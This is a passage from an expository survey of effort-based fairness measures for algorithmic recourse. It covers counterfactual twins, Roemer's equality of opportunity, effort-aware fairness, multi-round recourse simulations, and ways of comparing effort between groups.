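| Person | Cheapest recourse | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | Work 92 hours a week | 67.0 |
| Twin: non-American man | Become self-employed and work 92 hours a week | 61.7 |
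| Twin: American woman | Get a professional degree | 6.4 |
| Twin: American man | Get a professional degree | 5.5 |

Nationality accounts for nearly all of the difference. Changing only her sex lowers the cost by about 5, while changing only her nationality lowers it by about 61.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though. The woman's 67 is the number of extra hours she would have to work each week. A professional degree counts as about 6 for her American twins, so the formula treats it as roughly equal to working six more hours a week. If the formula measured effort more realistically, the gap could be much smaller, or even reversed. The kind of change each would need is more informative than the size of the gap. The predictor would accept the American twins if they got a degree, while the woman's easiest route under the formula is a working week that hardly anyone could sustain.

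Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this a preliminary case study. They had to estimate the causal model from the data, and they warn that recourse calculated from such a model may not work in reality.

### Subsidies instead of a new predictor

Changing the predictor is not always a good remedy. In the credit card example, von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that only a predictor that accepts everyone or no one would make recourse perfectly fair, because the inequality comes from the spread of incomes. Changing the predictor also burdens whoever uses it, such as a bank that has to issue cards it would otherwise refuse.

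They therefore propose societal interventions, such as subsidies or tax breaks, which change the conditions that produce people's features. In their simulation, people with A = 0 receive a subsidy s if their background factor U is below a threshold t. The subsidy is never large enough to get anyone accepted, so it changes people's distance from the cutoff but not the decisions.

The best but most expensive option was to give 1.5 units to everyone in that group with U below −0.75. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the resulting effort as the same for both groups, but a short calculation shows that the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.12 rather than closing completely. The average shortfall in the subsidised group falls from 1.60 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 in the other group.

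The choice of comparator matters here as well, because the subsidy nearly closes the group gap but leaves differences between twins in both directions. Someone with A = 0 and U = −0.5 gets no subsidy and is still 1 unit short, twice their twin's shortfall. Someone with U = −1 was 2 units short and is now 0.5 short, half their twin's shortfall. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using the individual gap to decide whom to support in more complex cases, which could avoid some of these differences.

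They present the proposal as a starting point and acknowledge that such policies need much more study. They are concerned, for example, that some people who get a credit card may be unable to make their payments, which would harm those people, the bank or society.

### The objection to twins

All of these results assume that a person's twin is well defined. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption fails for categories like sex and race because these categories are not modular.

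They use the analogy of a causal model with one variable for being Catholic and others for attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. It would be odd to ask whether being Catholic causes these practices or results from them, since they are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

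Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Within departments, the gap vanished. The usual causal model has an arrow from sex to choice of department, which treats sex as separate from the expectations that lead men and women to different subjects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that those expectations are part of what sex means as a social status, and are why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong.

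In the lending model, the objection concerns the term 2A. The equation assumes that one can add 2 points to a person's employment history while leaving the person otherwise the same. If access to good jobs is part of what it means to belong to one group or the other, there may be no fact about what this applicant's employment history would have been in the other group, and so no fact about how much effort her twin would need.

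Rejecting twins does not justify matching, however. Álvarez and Ruggieri quote Kohler-Hausmann's earlier argument that it is a mistake to talk about identical people who differ only in their racial status, because race affects how others interpret all their other traits. The same employment history may mean different things for two people of different races. The objection is weaker against comparisons with another group's average effort, because these do not describe any individual as a member of a different group. Backtracking also avoids changing the protected attribute, but it requires a similar judgement about which circumstances belong to that attribute.

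### Replies to the objection

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the criterion of that name, anticipated some of these doubts. It treats an intervention on race as shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes one aspect of race, how employers perceive it. On this view, denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive, because the reason for calling a decision unfair is that a plausible causal chain leads to it from race or sex.

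A related reply to the worry that nobody can physically change a person's race draws an analogy with smoking. Researchers cannot force people to smoke, but they can still infer its effects by comparing smokers with non-smokers who are similar in other relevant respects. Mossé and colleagues accept this reply to the worry. However, it does not settle which respects are relevant, and the constructivist objection depends on that question.

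Others replace race with something easier to change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews several such proposals. VanderWeele and Robinson suggest asking about interventions on factors like education and socioeconomic status, and Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" whose parts researchers can study separately. Mossé and colleagues build on this idea but doubt that it helps to study the perception of race instead of race itself. If race partly consists of names and schools, the perception of race will be just as hard to separate from the perception of names and schools.

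Even when the category is clear, someone has to decide which of the individual's other traits the comparator should share. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman who is attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman who is attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparators differ from him in sex, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what should count as discrimination.

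Critics who accept causal models have a further concern, which is that data cannot confirm what a twin would be like. *Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledges that structural equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable. The lending model shows why. Suppose the true equation is not the one above but

X₁ := 4 + 2A + (1 − 2A)U₁

This reverses the sign of U₁ for people with A = 1. Because U₁ follows a symmetrical bell curve, both equations give exactly the same distribution of X₁ in each group, so even an experiment that assigned A at random could not distinguish between them.

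The two equations can still disagree about individuals. Take an applicant with A = 0, X₁ = 5 and X₂ = 2, who needs 3 points. Under the original equation, her twin has X₁ = 7 and needs 1 point, so the gap is 2. Under the alternative, her twin has X₁ = 5 and also needs 3 points, so the gap is 0. Most people would find the original equation more natural because it does not turn strong applicants into weak ones, but choosing it is still an assumption. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) goes further and argues that models with independent background factors often cannot represent the correct counterfactuals.

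Before using such counterfactuals, researchers must specify what the social categories are and what a different version of a person would be, a requirement that Carey and Wu report. In the lending model, suppose that 1.5 of the 2 points come from schooling and 0.5 from employers' preferences. The twin of the applicant with X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 3 then needs 1 point if both change, 1.5 if only schooling changes, and 2.5 if only employers' preferences change. The gap therefore depends on which twin the auditor uses, and an auditor who publishes it should say which.

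## Should unequal starting points and unequal costs count?

Auditors usually measure required effort from a person's current features, so two applicants with identical features need the same change, even if one had to overcome much more to get this far. *Effort-aware Fairness* calls this the "identical CVs" problem.

The same change may also be harder for one applicant than for the other, but a cost function that uses only the size of the change gives both the same score.

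### Roemer's theory of equal opportunity

The economist John Roemer has a theory of when such differences in background should count. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) explains a person's outcome by circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are things people cannot control, or that society does not want to hold them responsible for, such as their parents' income. Effort consists of the actions society does hold them responsible for. Policy is whatever a government or another planner can adjust, such as school funding. Opportunities are equal when outcomes depend, as far as possible, only on effort.

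People with the same circumstances form a type. *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer, 2024) gives an example with five circumstances. Sex, race and rural or urban upbringing have two values each, and family income and IQ have four each. That makes 128 types, with about 8,000 people in each if the population is about a million.

The amount of effort that people make also varies between types. Children in well-funded schools, for example, tend to stay in education longer. No individual is responsible for how effort is distributed in their type, so Roemer treats that distribution as one more circumstance and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of Opportunity*, distinguish the level of effort, e, from the degree of effort, π:

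π = G_t(e)

A person's π is G_t(e), the share of people in their type t whose effort is no higher than their own effort e. Two people have tried equally hard if they have the same π.

Roemer gives an example in which effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. If we multiply these numbers by ten and read them as weekly hours of study, we get:

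| Rank within type | Hours, advantaged type | Hours, disadvantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.5 | 5 |
| 60th percentile | 16 | 8.5 |
| Top | 20 | 12.5 |

A student who studies for 12.5 hours ranks at the top of the disadvantaged type for effort, but would rank below three quarters of the advantaged type. Roemer makes the same point with Jack, who comes from an advantaged background, and Jill, who does not. If both are at the 60th percentile of their types, they have made equal efforts, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours. In the table, he studies for 16 hours and she for 8.5. Roemer adds that this comparison makes sense only if a causal theory explains why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study.

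The best policy, on this account, maximises

∫ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ

where v_t(π, φ) is the outcome under policy φ for people in type t with degree of effort π, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For each degree of effort, the planner finds the type with the worst outcome, and then chooses the policy that makes the average of these worst outcomes as high as possible. One application concerned school funding and the later wages of young American men. Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, reports the result: $5,360 for those whose more educated parent had less than eight years of schooling, and $1,110 for those with a parent who had some higher education, in 1989 dollars.

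### Applying rank to a predictor

Roemer's theory concerns effort that people have already made, but an auditor could also use it to judge the effort a predictor requires. Suppose a college's predictor accepts anyone who studies for at least 12 hours a week, and one student from each type in the table studies for 11. Both need one more hour, so the usual comparison finds no gap. But 12 hours is the 20th percentile of the advantaged type and the 95th percentile of the disadvantaged type, so the disadvantaged student has to work harder than almost everyone else in her circumstances to get in.

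Measuring the change in rank would not show this, because both students would climb ten percentiles but have to reach different ranks.

To require equal degrees of effort, the college could set cutoffs of 16 hours for one type and 8.5 for the other. It would then make different decisions about students with the same record. Roemer accepts that a planner may want to rule out such policies. In his example, a health ministry wants to equalise life expectancy between rich and poor, but gives everyone with the same disease the same treatment so that doctors need not ask about patients' background and habits. Only the poor get tuberculosis in this example, so the ministry can still help them by spending more on treating it.

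Roemer thinks children are not responsible for their actions until some age in adolescence, perhaps 16, so everything they did before then, including any studying, counts as circumstance rather than effort. An admissions predictor that relied on grades from before that age would therefore score applicants entirely on their circumstances.

### Objections to judging effort by rank

Researchers often have no data on effort. Roemer therefore assumes that all differences in outcome within a type come from effort, so a person's income rank within their type, for instance, is also their effort rank. This counts luck and any unmeasured circumstances as effort. Roemer acknowledges the problem and says the resulting estimates of unequal opportunity are too low. He recommends measuring as many circumstances as possible, and mentions Swedish data that allow for more than a thousand types. Most fairness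 audits have only two groups, and an auditor who treated men and women as the only types would count the advantages of having rich parents as effort.

Jenkins reports a more basic objection by the philosopher Mathias Risse. Roemer wants to hold people responsible only for what they can control, but Jill's rank depends on how much other people of her type study, which she does not control. If all the others studied for two more hours, their hours would range from 4.5 to 14.5, and Jill's 8.5 hours would put her at the 40th percentile instead of the 60th. By Roemer's measure she would have tried less hard, although she had studied just as long.

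One could reply that other people's behaviour is evidence of how hard something is. If the others study more because a library has opened nearby, studying has become easier for Jill too, and her 8.5 hours are less impressive. But if they simply decided to work harder, her rank has dropped for reasons unrelated to her own effort.

Jenkins also doubts that people with the same rank have made the same effort. He describes two steelworkers of the same type. One enjoys company, spends his evenings among heavy smokers, and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes. The other prefers to be alone and doesn't smoke. The loner has tried harder if effort is judged by the number of cigarettes, but he never had to resist any pressure to smoke.

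Dividing the steelworkers into sociable and unsociable types might solve this problem, and Jenkins accepts that more detailed types would meet part of his objection. But each division leaves fewer people in each type, and someone who is alone in a type has no meaningful rank. Roemer replies to examples of this kind that social science aims to be approximately right, not to classify every case correctly. That is a reasonable defence of using rank to compare large groups or allocate school funding, but a weaker defence of a verdict about one rejected applicant, who may be misclassified.

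### Disadvantage times improvement

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, in *Effort-aware Fairness*, measure effort already spent without using ranks. They adopt a philosophical account of effort as a force that works against resistance, and they take their formula from Newton's second law, which states that force equals mass times acceleration:

E = m × a

Here m is "inertia", the disadvantage a person could not control, such as growing up in poverty, and a is how fast the person's features have improved. The same improvement counts as more effort for a more disadvantaged person.

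The acceleration of annual income would be an odd measure because it can be negative even when income rises every year. If someone earns $60,000, then $90,000 and then $100,000, the raises shrink from $30,000 to $10,000, so the acceleration is −$20,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the running total of income. In this example, the total is $60,000, then $150,000 and then $250,000. It grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so its acceleration is +$10,000.

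This is the last raise. The earlier raise of $30,000 has no effect, so someone who earned $90,000, $90,000 and $100,000 would get the same score. With four years of data, the measure averages the last two annual changes and again ignores the first.

The full formula for income is

E = m × σ(A), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where A is the average acceleration in units of $10,000. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so that a fall in income never produces negative effort. For arrests, where an increase is bad, the formula is m × (1 − σ(A)).

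Nguyen and colleagues had no data on whether the adults in their datasets grew up poor, so they used race as a proxy, which they describe as imperfect. They took the child poverty rate for each race in the United States in 2012 and divided it by the highest rate. The rate was 39% for Black children and 13% for white children, so m is 1 for every Black person and 0.33 for every white person. The formula then gives these scores:

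| Household | Average annual change in income | E |
|---|---|---|
| White | +$20,000 | 0.29 |
| White | none | 0.17 |
| Black | none | 0.50 |
| Black | −$5,000 | 0.38 |

A white household cannot score above 0.33, however fast its income rises, while a Black household scores above 0.33 unless its income falls by more than about $6,900 a year. The value of m is low even for a white person who grew up in poverty and high even for a Black person from a wealthy family.

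The proxy also distorts comparisons between races. The group criterion in *Effort-aware Fairness* requires similar predictions for people with similar effort scores. But a white household whose income rises by about $22,000 a year and a Black household whose income falls by about $8,500 a year both score 0.3. A lender would have good reason to make different predictions about these two households, regardless of race. Data on each person's own childhood would avoid this problem.

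### What the experiment tested

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people consider improvement over time when judging fairness. The 149 participants were US residents with a bachelor's degree. Each saw graphs of either households' incomes or defendants' arrests over several years. They rated how much two households or defendants differed in their trajectory, in their total over the period, and overall. They also gave each household the risk score they considered fair for missing a credit card payment, or each defendant the one they considered fair for committing a violent crime.

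| Judgement | Feature | Correlation with difference in trajectory | Correlation with difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | Income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Overall difference | Arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Difference in fair risk scores | Income | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Difference in fair risk scores | Arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Trajectory had the stronger correlation in every case, and all four differences were statistically significant.

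These results support including trajectory in a measure of how similar two people are. They don't support the other half of the formula, because participants learned nothing about anyone's childhood and did not judge whether disadvantage should count. They also don't show that participants saw a rising income as a sign of effort, because a falling income is also an ordinary reason to expect missed payments. One participant suggested that a household's income might have dropped because of retirement or a lost job.

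Nguyen and colleagues then used their measure to audit three models that predict missed credit card payments, with survey data on 704 households. For each pair of households, the difference in predicted risk should be no larger than the difference in their situations, which combines effort and total income:

d = √( α(E₁ − E₂)² + (1 − α)(S₁ − S₂)² )

S is total income, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α is the weight given to effort. With equal weights, the fairness scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.91 for a random forest, 0.88 for logistic regression and 0.80 for XGBoost. Using the experiment's weights, about two thirds for effort and one third for income, lowered each score by only 0.01. But the experiment's participants had weighed trajectories, while E also includes the proxy for disadvantage.

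Measures based on recourse are useful in an audit because the effort they measure depends on the model. The auditor wants to know how much effort this particular predictor requires. Past effort doesn't show this, since it is the same for a harsh predictor and a lenient one. Critics object that a person's required effort changes whenever the model changes, which would be a flaw in a measure of someone's past effort.

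### When one attempt is not enough

People with a worse starting point can also lose more time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes two students, Anne and Dawn, whom an algorithm rejects for a gifted programme. Anne's score is just below the cutoff and Dawn's is much lower. Both improve considerably. Anne gets in at her next attempt, while Dawn applies three more times without success.

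Required effort, as usually defined, assumes that the cutoff will still be the same when a person reapplies. If places are limited, other applicants may raise it in the meantime. Bell and colleagues therefore measure what happens over several rounds. Effort-to-recourse is the average of all the changes made by people who were first rejected and later accepted:

ETR = (1/|D|) × Σ C(x)

D is the set of these people, and C(x) is the total cost of the changes person x made in all rounds. The effort ratio divides the disadvantaged group's average by the advantaged group's. Time-to-recourse is the average number of rounds between a person's first rejection and their acceptance. Neither measure includes people who never succeed, but Bell and colleagues found that including those people's effort did not change the results.

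They tested the measures in a simulation that starts with 1,000 applicants. In each of 20 rounds, 100 applicants win places and leave, 100 new ones arrive, and the rejected applicants try to improve. Each group has strong and weak applicants. Strong applicants have the same average score in both groups, but weak applicants in the disadvantaged group start up to three standard deviations below weak applicants in the other group. The groups may also differ in how much their members improve between rounds. In every version, the two groups had almost equal acceptance rates.

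Bell and colleagues compared ordinary selection, which accepts the highest scores overall, with a rule based on Roemer's theory. Roemer's rule accepts the highest scorers within each group, in proportion to the group's size, so applicants compete only with others in their group. The table shows the preprint's averages over 100 runs. Extra rounds are the additional time the disadvantaged group needs.

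| Who improves more per round | Initial gap | Effort ratio, ordinary | Extra rounds, ordinary | Effort ratio, within groups | Extra rounds, within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither group | 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged, by a factor of 2 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Advantaged, by a factor of 2 | 3 | 1.43 | 2.53 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
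| Disadvantaged, by a factor of 2 | 0 | 1.06 | −1.34 | 1.37 | −0.10 |
| Disadvantaged, by a factor of 2 | 3 | 1.61 | −0.17 | 1.67 | −0.05 |

In the simulation, when the initial gap was largest and both groups improved equally per round, successful members of the disadvantaged group needed 64% more effort and about one and a half more rounds. When they improved twice as fast as the other group, they succeeded at about the same time but still needed 61% more effort. Bell and colleagues conclude that effort alone may not be enough to overcome a worse start.

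Selection within groups nearly removed the difference in time in every version. It also reduced the effort ratio when the groups improved equally fast and started three standard deviations apart. But it raised the ratio when the disadvantaged group improved faster, although the text of the preprint describes an improvement there too. The clearest case is the one where the groups started out equal and one worked harder. Selection within groups raised that group's effort ratio from 1.06 to 1.37, because its members then competed only with other hard workers. This illustrates Risse's objection that how much effort people need depends on how hard others in their group try.

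The effort ratio also departs from Roemer's theory, on which Bell and colleagues base their approach. It compares how much two groups changed their features, whereas Roemer thinks that such amounts are not comparable between types. Only the selection rule follows his principle of comparing people with others in the same circumstances.

Another remedy adds examples of successful recourse to the training data and retrains the model. With the largest initial gap and equal improvement, it lowered the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.24 but increased the delay from 1.57 to 2.48 rounds. Bell and colleagues suspect that more people reach an easier cutoff, which increases competition. Combining this remedy with selection within groups lowered the effort ratio to 1.06. They also tried Gupta and colleagues' method of equalising distances from the decision boundary. In one experiment, the boundary gradually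 turned around until people had an incentive to make their features worse.

The later version of the study, *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (2025), calls the approach "effort-aware fairness". Despite the name, the approach concerns the effort needed to reverse a decision, not the past effort that Nguyen and colleagues measure.

### How the weights can reverse a verdict

Comparisons of effort also depend on how the cost function weighs different kinds of change. Suppose a lender requires a minimum monthly income and a minimum amount of savings, and two applicants fall short of both. Ana needs $400 more income and $1,000 more savings. Ben needs $200 more income and $3,000 more savings. Let w₁ be the cost of each additional $100 of monthly income and w₂ the cost of each additional $1,000 of savings. Then

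Ana's effort = 4w₁ + w₂

Ben's effort = 2w₁ + 3w₂

| Weight on income, w₁ | Weight on savings, w₂ | Ana | Ben | Who needs more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 | Ana |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Ben |

Ana needs more effort whenever w₁ is larger than w₂. If she and Ben are typical of the women and men the lender rejects, the weights determine whether the predictor is fair, unfair to women or unfair to men. Dividing each change by the feature's range, as Raimondi and colleagues do, is still a choice of weights, based on the spread of the data.

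Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If Ana needed $400 more income and $4,000 more savings, she would need more effort than Ben under any positive weights. An auditor can try a range of plausible weights and report whether the gap ever changes direction.

### Which difficulties should count?

So far, the weights have been the same for everyone. Now suppose Ana has young children and finds it twice as hard as Ben to earn an extra $100. If every other weight is 1, she needs 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 units of effort and he still needs 5. Different weights could also create an effort gap between two applicants with identical shortfalls.

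However, not every difficulty seems like grounds for a complaint. Someone might find it hard to save because they enjoy expensive wine. Roemer and Trannoy recount a philosophical debate about such cases, in which Ronald Dworkin argued that society does not owe people extra resources to satisfy expensive tastes, as long as they identify with those tastes and do not regard them as a compulsion. By that standard, an auditor should not count the wine lover's difficulty in saving as a burden imposed by the predictor.

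G. A. Cohen objected that people's preferences are partly products of their circumstances. His example is someone who grows up poor, attends poorly resourced schools, and comes to dislike education because it was so hard to succeed there. Dworkin would presumably hold this person responsible for the low income that results, and Cohen would not. The same question arises when a lender's predictor favours applicants with more education. If Cohen is right, such an applicant's reluctance to return to school is a real cost, even though it looks like a preference.

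Roemer and Trannoy let each society decide what people are responsible for. An auditor who uses a questionnaire to find out how hard people find a change therefore cannot tell from that alone which answers should count. The auditor would also have to ask why they find it hard, or decide in advance which reasons to accept.

### When people cannot change the same things

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues study individual differences of this kind in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, a paper from April 2026. The cost to person u is

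cost_u = Σ w_(u,i) × (cost of the change in feature i)

where w_(u,i) is how hard person u finds it to change feature i. Before the system recommends anything, it would ask people which features they can change at all, and then to rank the rest by difficulty or give each a score.

For their main experiment, they used artificial loan data modelled on the German Credit dataset, with four features that people can normally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They randomly chose which of these each simulated person could change, then searched for the realistic recourse that took the least effort, with full knowledge of the causal model.

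| Features each person can change | Share with realistic recourse | Average cost of that recourse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

The share of people with recourse fell by more than three quarters, while the average cost rose by only about a third. The average includes only people who still have recourse, so an auditor would also need a measure like Raimondi and colleagues' recourse discrepancy.

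Difficulty rankings had a milder effect. When the search did not use people's rankings, 61% of its recommendations included the change that the person found hardest. Weighting changes by their rank lowered this to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the weights rose. A ranking does not show whether a change is very difficult or impossible, so a system that collects only rankings may still recommend something that a person cannot do.

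Budde and colleagues then examined whether limits on what each person could change could create differences between groups. They gave each simulated person a race at random, so race was unrelated to income, savings or any other feature. Each person could change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and the others were more likely to be able to change the loan's amount and duration.

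When everyone could change all four features, women already faced higher costs than men, and the recommended changes would have left them with less realistic combinations of features. Assigning the profiles at random widened these gaps, and giving the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners widened them further. In another version, 90% of white people but only 5% of non-white people had the privileged profile. Racial differences then appeared even though race affected nothing else, and non-white women were worst off.

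An audit based on the assumption that everyone could change the same features would have found no racial gap. Budde and colleagues invented the profiles to illustrate that such gaps are possible, so the experiment cannot establish how large they are in reality. They also measured cost without the individual weights, so the gaps reflect how much people have to change, not how hard they find it.

### Asking people what changes cost them

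The best evidence about how hard a change is would come from the people who have to make it. Budde and colleagues had no representative data on what real applicants can change or find difficult, so they drew these limits and rankings at random. They mention psychological and qualitative studies suggesting that ranking options takes people little effort and can increase their satisfaction and trust. These findings support asking people, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether an extra $100 of income is harder to achieve than $1,000 of savings. Other researchers have developed methods that present a person with suggested changes and infer that person's cost function from the response.

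Data on how people respond to real decisions are also scarce. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset that records actual recourse, and even the standard example, a bank that tells rejected applicants what to change, does not seem to exist outside the research literature. The closest real practice they found is the reason codes that lenders in the United States give to rejected applicants. One code lists too many bank cards with high balances as the reason, but does not specify how many cards would be acceptable or how far the balances would have to fall, so applicants who receive it cannot tell how much effort they need.

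People's answers may also depend on how they expect them to be used. Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will be honest, since those who misreport their limits will get advice that doesn't suit them. But the researchers acknowledge that people may exaggerate their difficulties if the answers also determine who receives public support. The same could happen in a fairness audit if a group's reported costs affected how easily its members were accepted.

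## How should effort be compared between groups?

To compare groups, an auditor who knows how much effort each person needs must combine the individual figures. The usual method, introduced by Gupta and colleagues, averages the effort needed by the people whom the predictor rejects. Other methods include different people, compare whole distributions, or fix an amount of effort and compare what people could gain with it. An auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same predictor depending on the method used.

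### Rejected people or the whole group

Suppose a lender rejects 10% of men and 40% of women, and rejected men and rejected women each need an average of 2 units of effort to be accepted. The lender passes a test that compares these averages, because they are equal. Averaged over all applicants, however, the effort is 0.2 units per man and 0.8 per woman.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, recommend this population-wide cost. For group a, it is

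C(a) = E[ r(X) | Ŷ = 0, A = a ] × P(Ŷ = 0 | A = a)

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that fairness depends on who has to seek recourse as well as on how hard it is. They tested this on simulated data from von Kügelgen and colleagues, using a predictor trained with Gupta and colleagues' method. Rejected members of the two groups needed similar effort. But when accepted people were included and counted as needing no effort, the effort needed differed widely between the groups, because the predictor rejected many more people from one group.

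The average effort required of rejected people can also fall when a lender becomes stricter. Suppose a lender rejects two of ten women, who need 2 and 4 units of effort to be accepted, an average of 3. The lender then adds a paperwork requirement that two other women would each need 0.5 units to meet. The average among rejected women drops to 1.75, although no woman is better off and two are worse off. The average over all ten women rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

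However, the population-wide cost can be the same for a group with many small burdens and a group with a few large ones. If 40% of women need 2 units of effort and 10% of men need 8, the cost is 0.8 for both groups. An auditor can show the difference by reporting the rejection rate and the average effort among those rejected separately.

### Counting only people who deserve acceptance

Some rejections are correct, at least by the predictor's own standard. Social burden leaves these out and counts only the effort of people whose actual outcome is good (Y = 1):

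B(a) = E[ r(X) | Ŷ = 0, Y = 1, A = a ] × P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

The last factor is one minus the true positive rate. If a lender accepts 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group, it satisfies equality of opportunity. But if the creditworthy men it rejects need 1 unit and the creditworthy women need 3, the social burdens are 0.2 and 0.6. Barrainkua and colleagues trace such gaps to three sources: different true positive rates, different costs for the same change, and differences in where the wrongly rejected people start. (Other researchers use "burden" for the plain average over everyone rejected.)

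Social burden measures only the effort that a predictor's mistakes impose on people, and that effort is hard to justify on any view. But it leaves out applicants who would default today and could later become creditworthy, even though recourse might help them most. It also requires knowing Y for rejected people, and a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### People with no recourse

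Averaging effort leaves out rejected people who have no recourse, which can make their group look better off. Suppose a company rejects ten men and ten women. All ten men have recourse that takes 3 units of effort, while five of the women have recourse that takes 2 units and the other five have none. The average is 3 for men and 2 for women.

Kavouras and colleagues instead give everyone without recourse some maximum cost. The result then depends on the maximum:

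| Maximum cost | Average, men | Average, women |
|---|---|---|
| People without recourse left out | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |

No observation can show that 10 is a better choice than 4. Reporting the share of people with recourse separately avoids this choice, as Raimondi and colleagues do with their recourse discrepancy. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) divides one group's share by the other's, so a score of 1 means equal access.

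Another option from Kavouras and colleagues is to compare the effort needed for a given share of the rejected people in each group to reverse their rejections. Reversing half of the rejections takes an effort of 3 for men and 2 for women. Reversing 60% still takes 3 for men, but no amount of effort is enough for women.

### Averages and distributions

In Kavouras and colleagues' promotion example, one outlier makes the average effort of the second race higher than that of the first. Suppose that changes that require an effort above 2 are unrealistic, perhaps because they would take too long. Only 60% of the first race's rejected employees can get promoted within that limit, compared with 80% of the second's. Comparing averages therefore suggests unfairness against the second race, while comparing how many can get promoted within the limit suggests unfairness against the first.

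To see both facts at once, an auditor can plot the share of rejected people who have recourse for each possible budget c:

F_a(c) = P( r(X) ≤ c | Ŷ = 0, A = a )

The strictest criterion in the paper requires this curve to be the same for every group. The curve keeps all the information about how effort varies within a group, and it levels off below 100% if some people have no recourse. However, comparing curves may not give a clear answer, because curves from real data rarely coincide, and when they cross, someone has to decide which budgets matter.

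Two groups can also have identical curves but need different kinds of change. In one part of the promotion example, employees of both races need the same amounts of effort, but one race mostly needs more valuable contracts, while the other needs to work more efficiently. Efficiency training would get two thirds of one race promoted and nobody of the other. Kavouras and colleagues therefore also compare how well a single action works when an organisation applies it to everyone and bears the cost.

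One criterion needs no cost function. It requires each group to have the same number of actions that would work for at least a given share of its members. This avoids having to weigh income against savings, but the result depends on how the auditor lists the actions. For example, splitting one training course into three similar ones could change the verdict.

### When people move but the distribution does not

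Bynum and colleagues define group-level effort (their Definition 10) by comparing the present distribution of a group's opportunity set with its distribution under a different decision. This comparison can miss effort entirely because it doesn't track which individuals move where.

For example, a translation agency hires only people who have studied a language other than their mother tongue. Let N be an applicant's mother tongue, which is fixed, and S the language they have studied, with 0 for English and 1 for French. The agency accepts an applicant only if S differs from N, and it rejects two people:

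| Applicant | N | Present S | S needed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker who studied English | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French speaker who studied French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one person has studied English and another French, and each has to learn the other's language. If the redraw makes both languages equally likely, the distribution of S, the language studied, is half and half before and after. Any distance between the two distributions is therefore zero, but the average of the individual efforts is 1.

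This can create a gap between groups whose members need the same effort. If another group's rejected applicants were all English speakers who had studied English, each would also need a move of 1. The distribution of S would shift from all English to all French, so the group-level effort would be 1 instead of zero.

Bynum and colleagues' group criterion for equal opportunity also compares distributions:

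P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, G = g) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, G = g′)

If the agency hired people from a third group regardless of which language they had studied, their successful draws would be half English and half French, like those of the first two applicants combined. By the criterion, opportunity would be equal for the decision to hire, even though people in the third group can choose either language and the first two applicants have only one option each.

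A different distortion arises because the measure gives less weight to people whose draws rarely change the prediction. Take two rejected people with S = 0, and let the distance be the difference between average values of S. The first person succeeds in 90% of draws, always at S = 1. The second succeeds in 10%, always at S = 5. The average over the successful draws is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 1.4

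Weighting both people equally would give 3. If the second person's chance falls to 1%, the pooled average drops to about 1.04, so the group appears to need less effort because one member has become less likely to succeed. Averaging each person's effort first, then averaging across people, would prevent this, except for people who never succeed.

### Fixing the effort instead of the outcome

All of these methods fix the outcome and compare the effort needed to reach it. Heidari and colleagues also did the reverse. They considered predictors that give a number, such as a grade, and defined a person's reward as the increase in the prediction after a change. Each of their three measures is an average over a group, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' averages:

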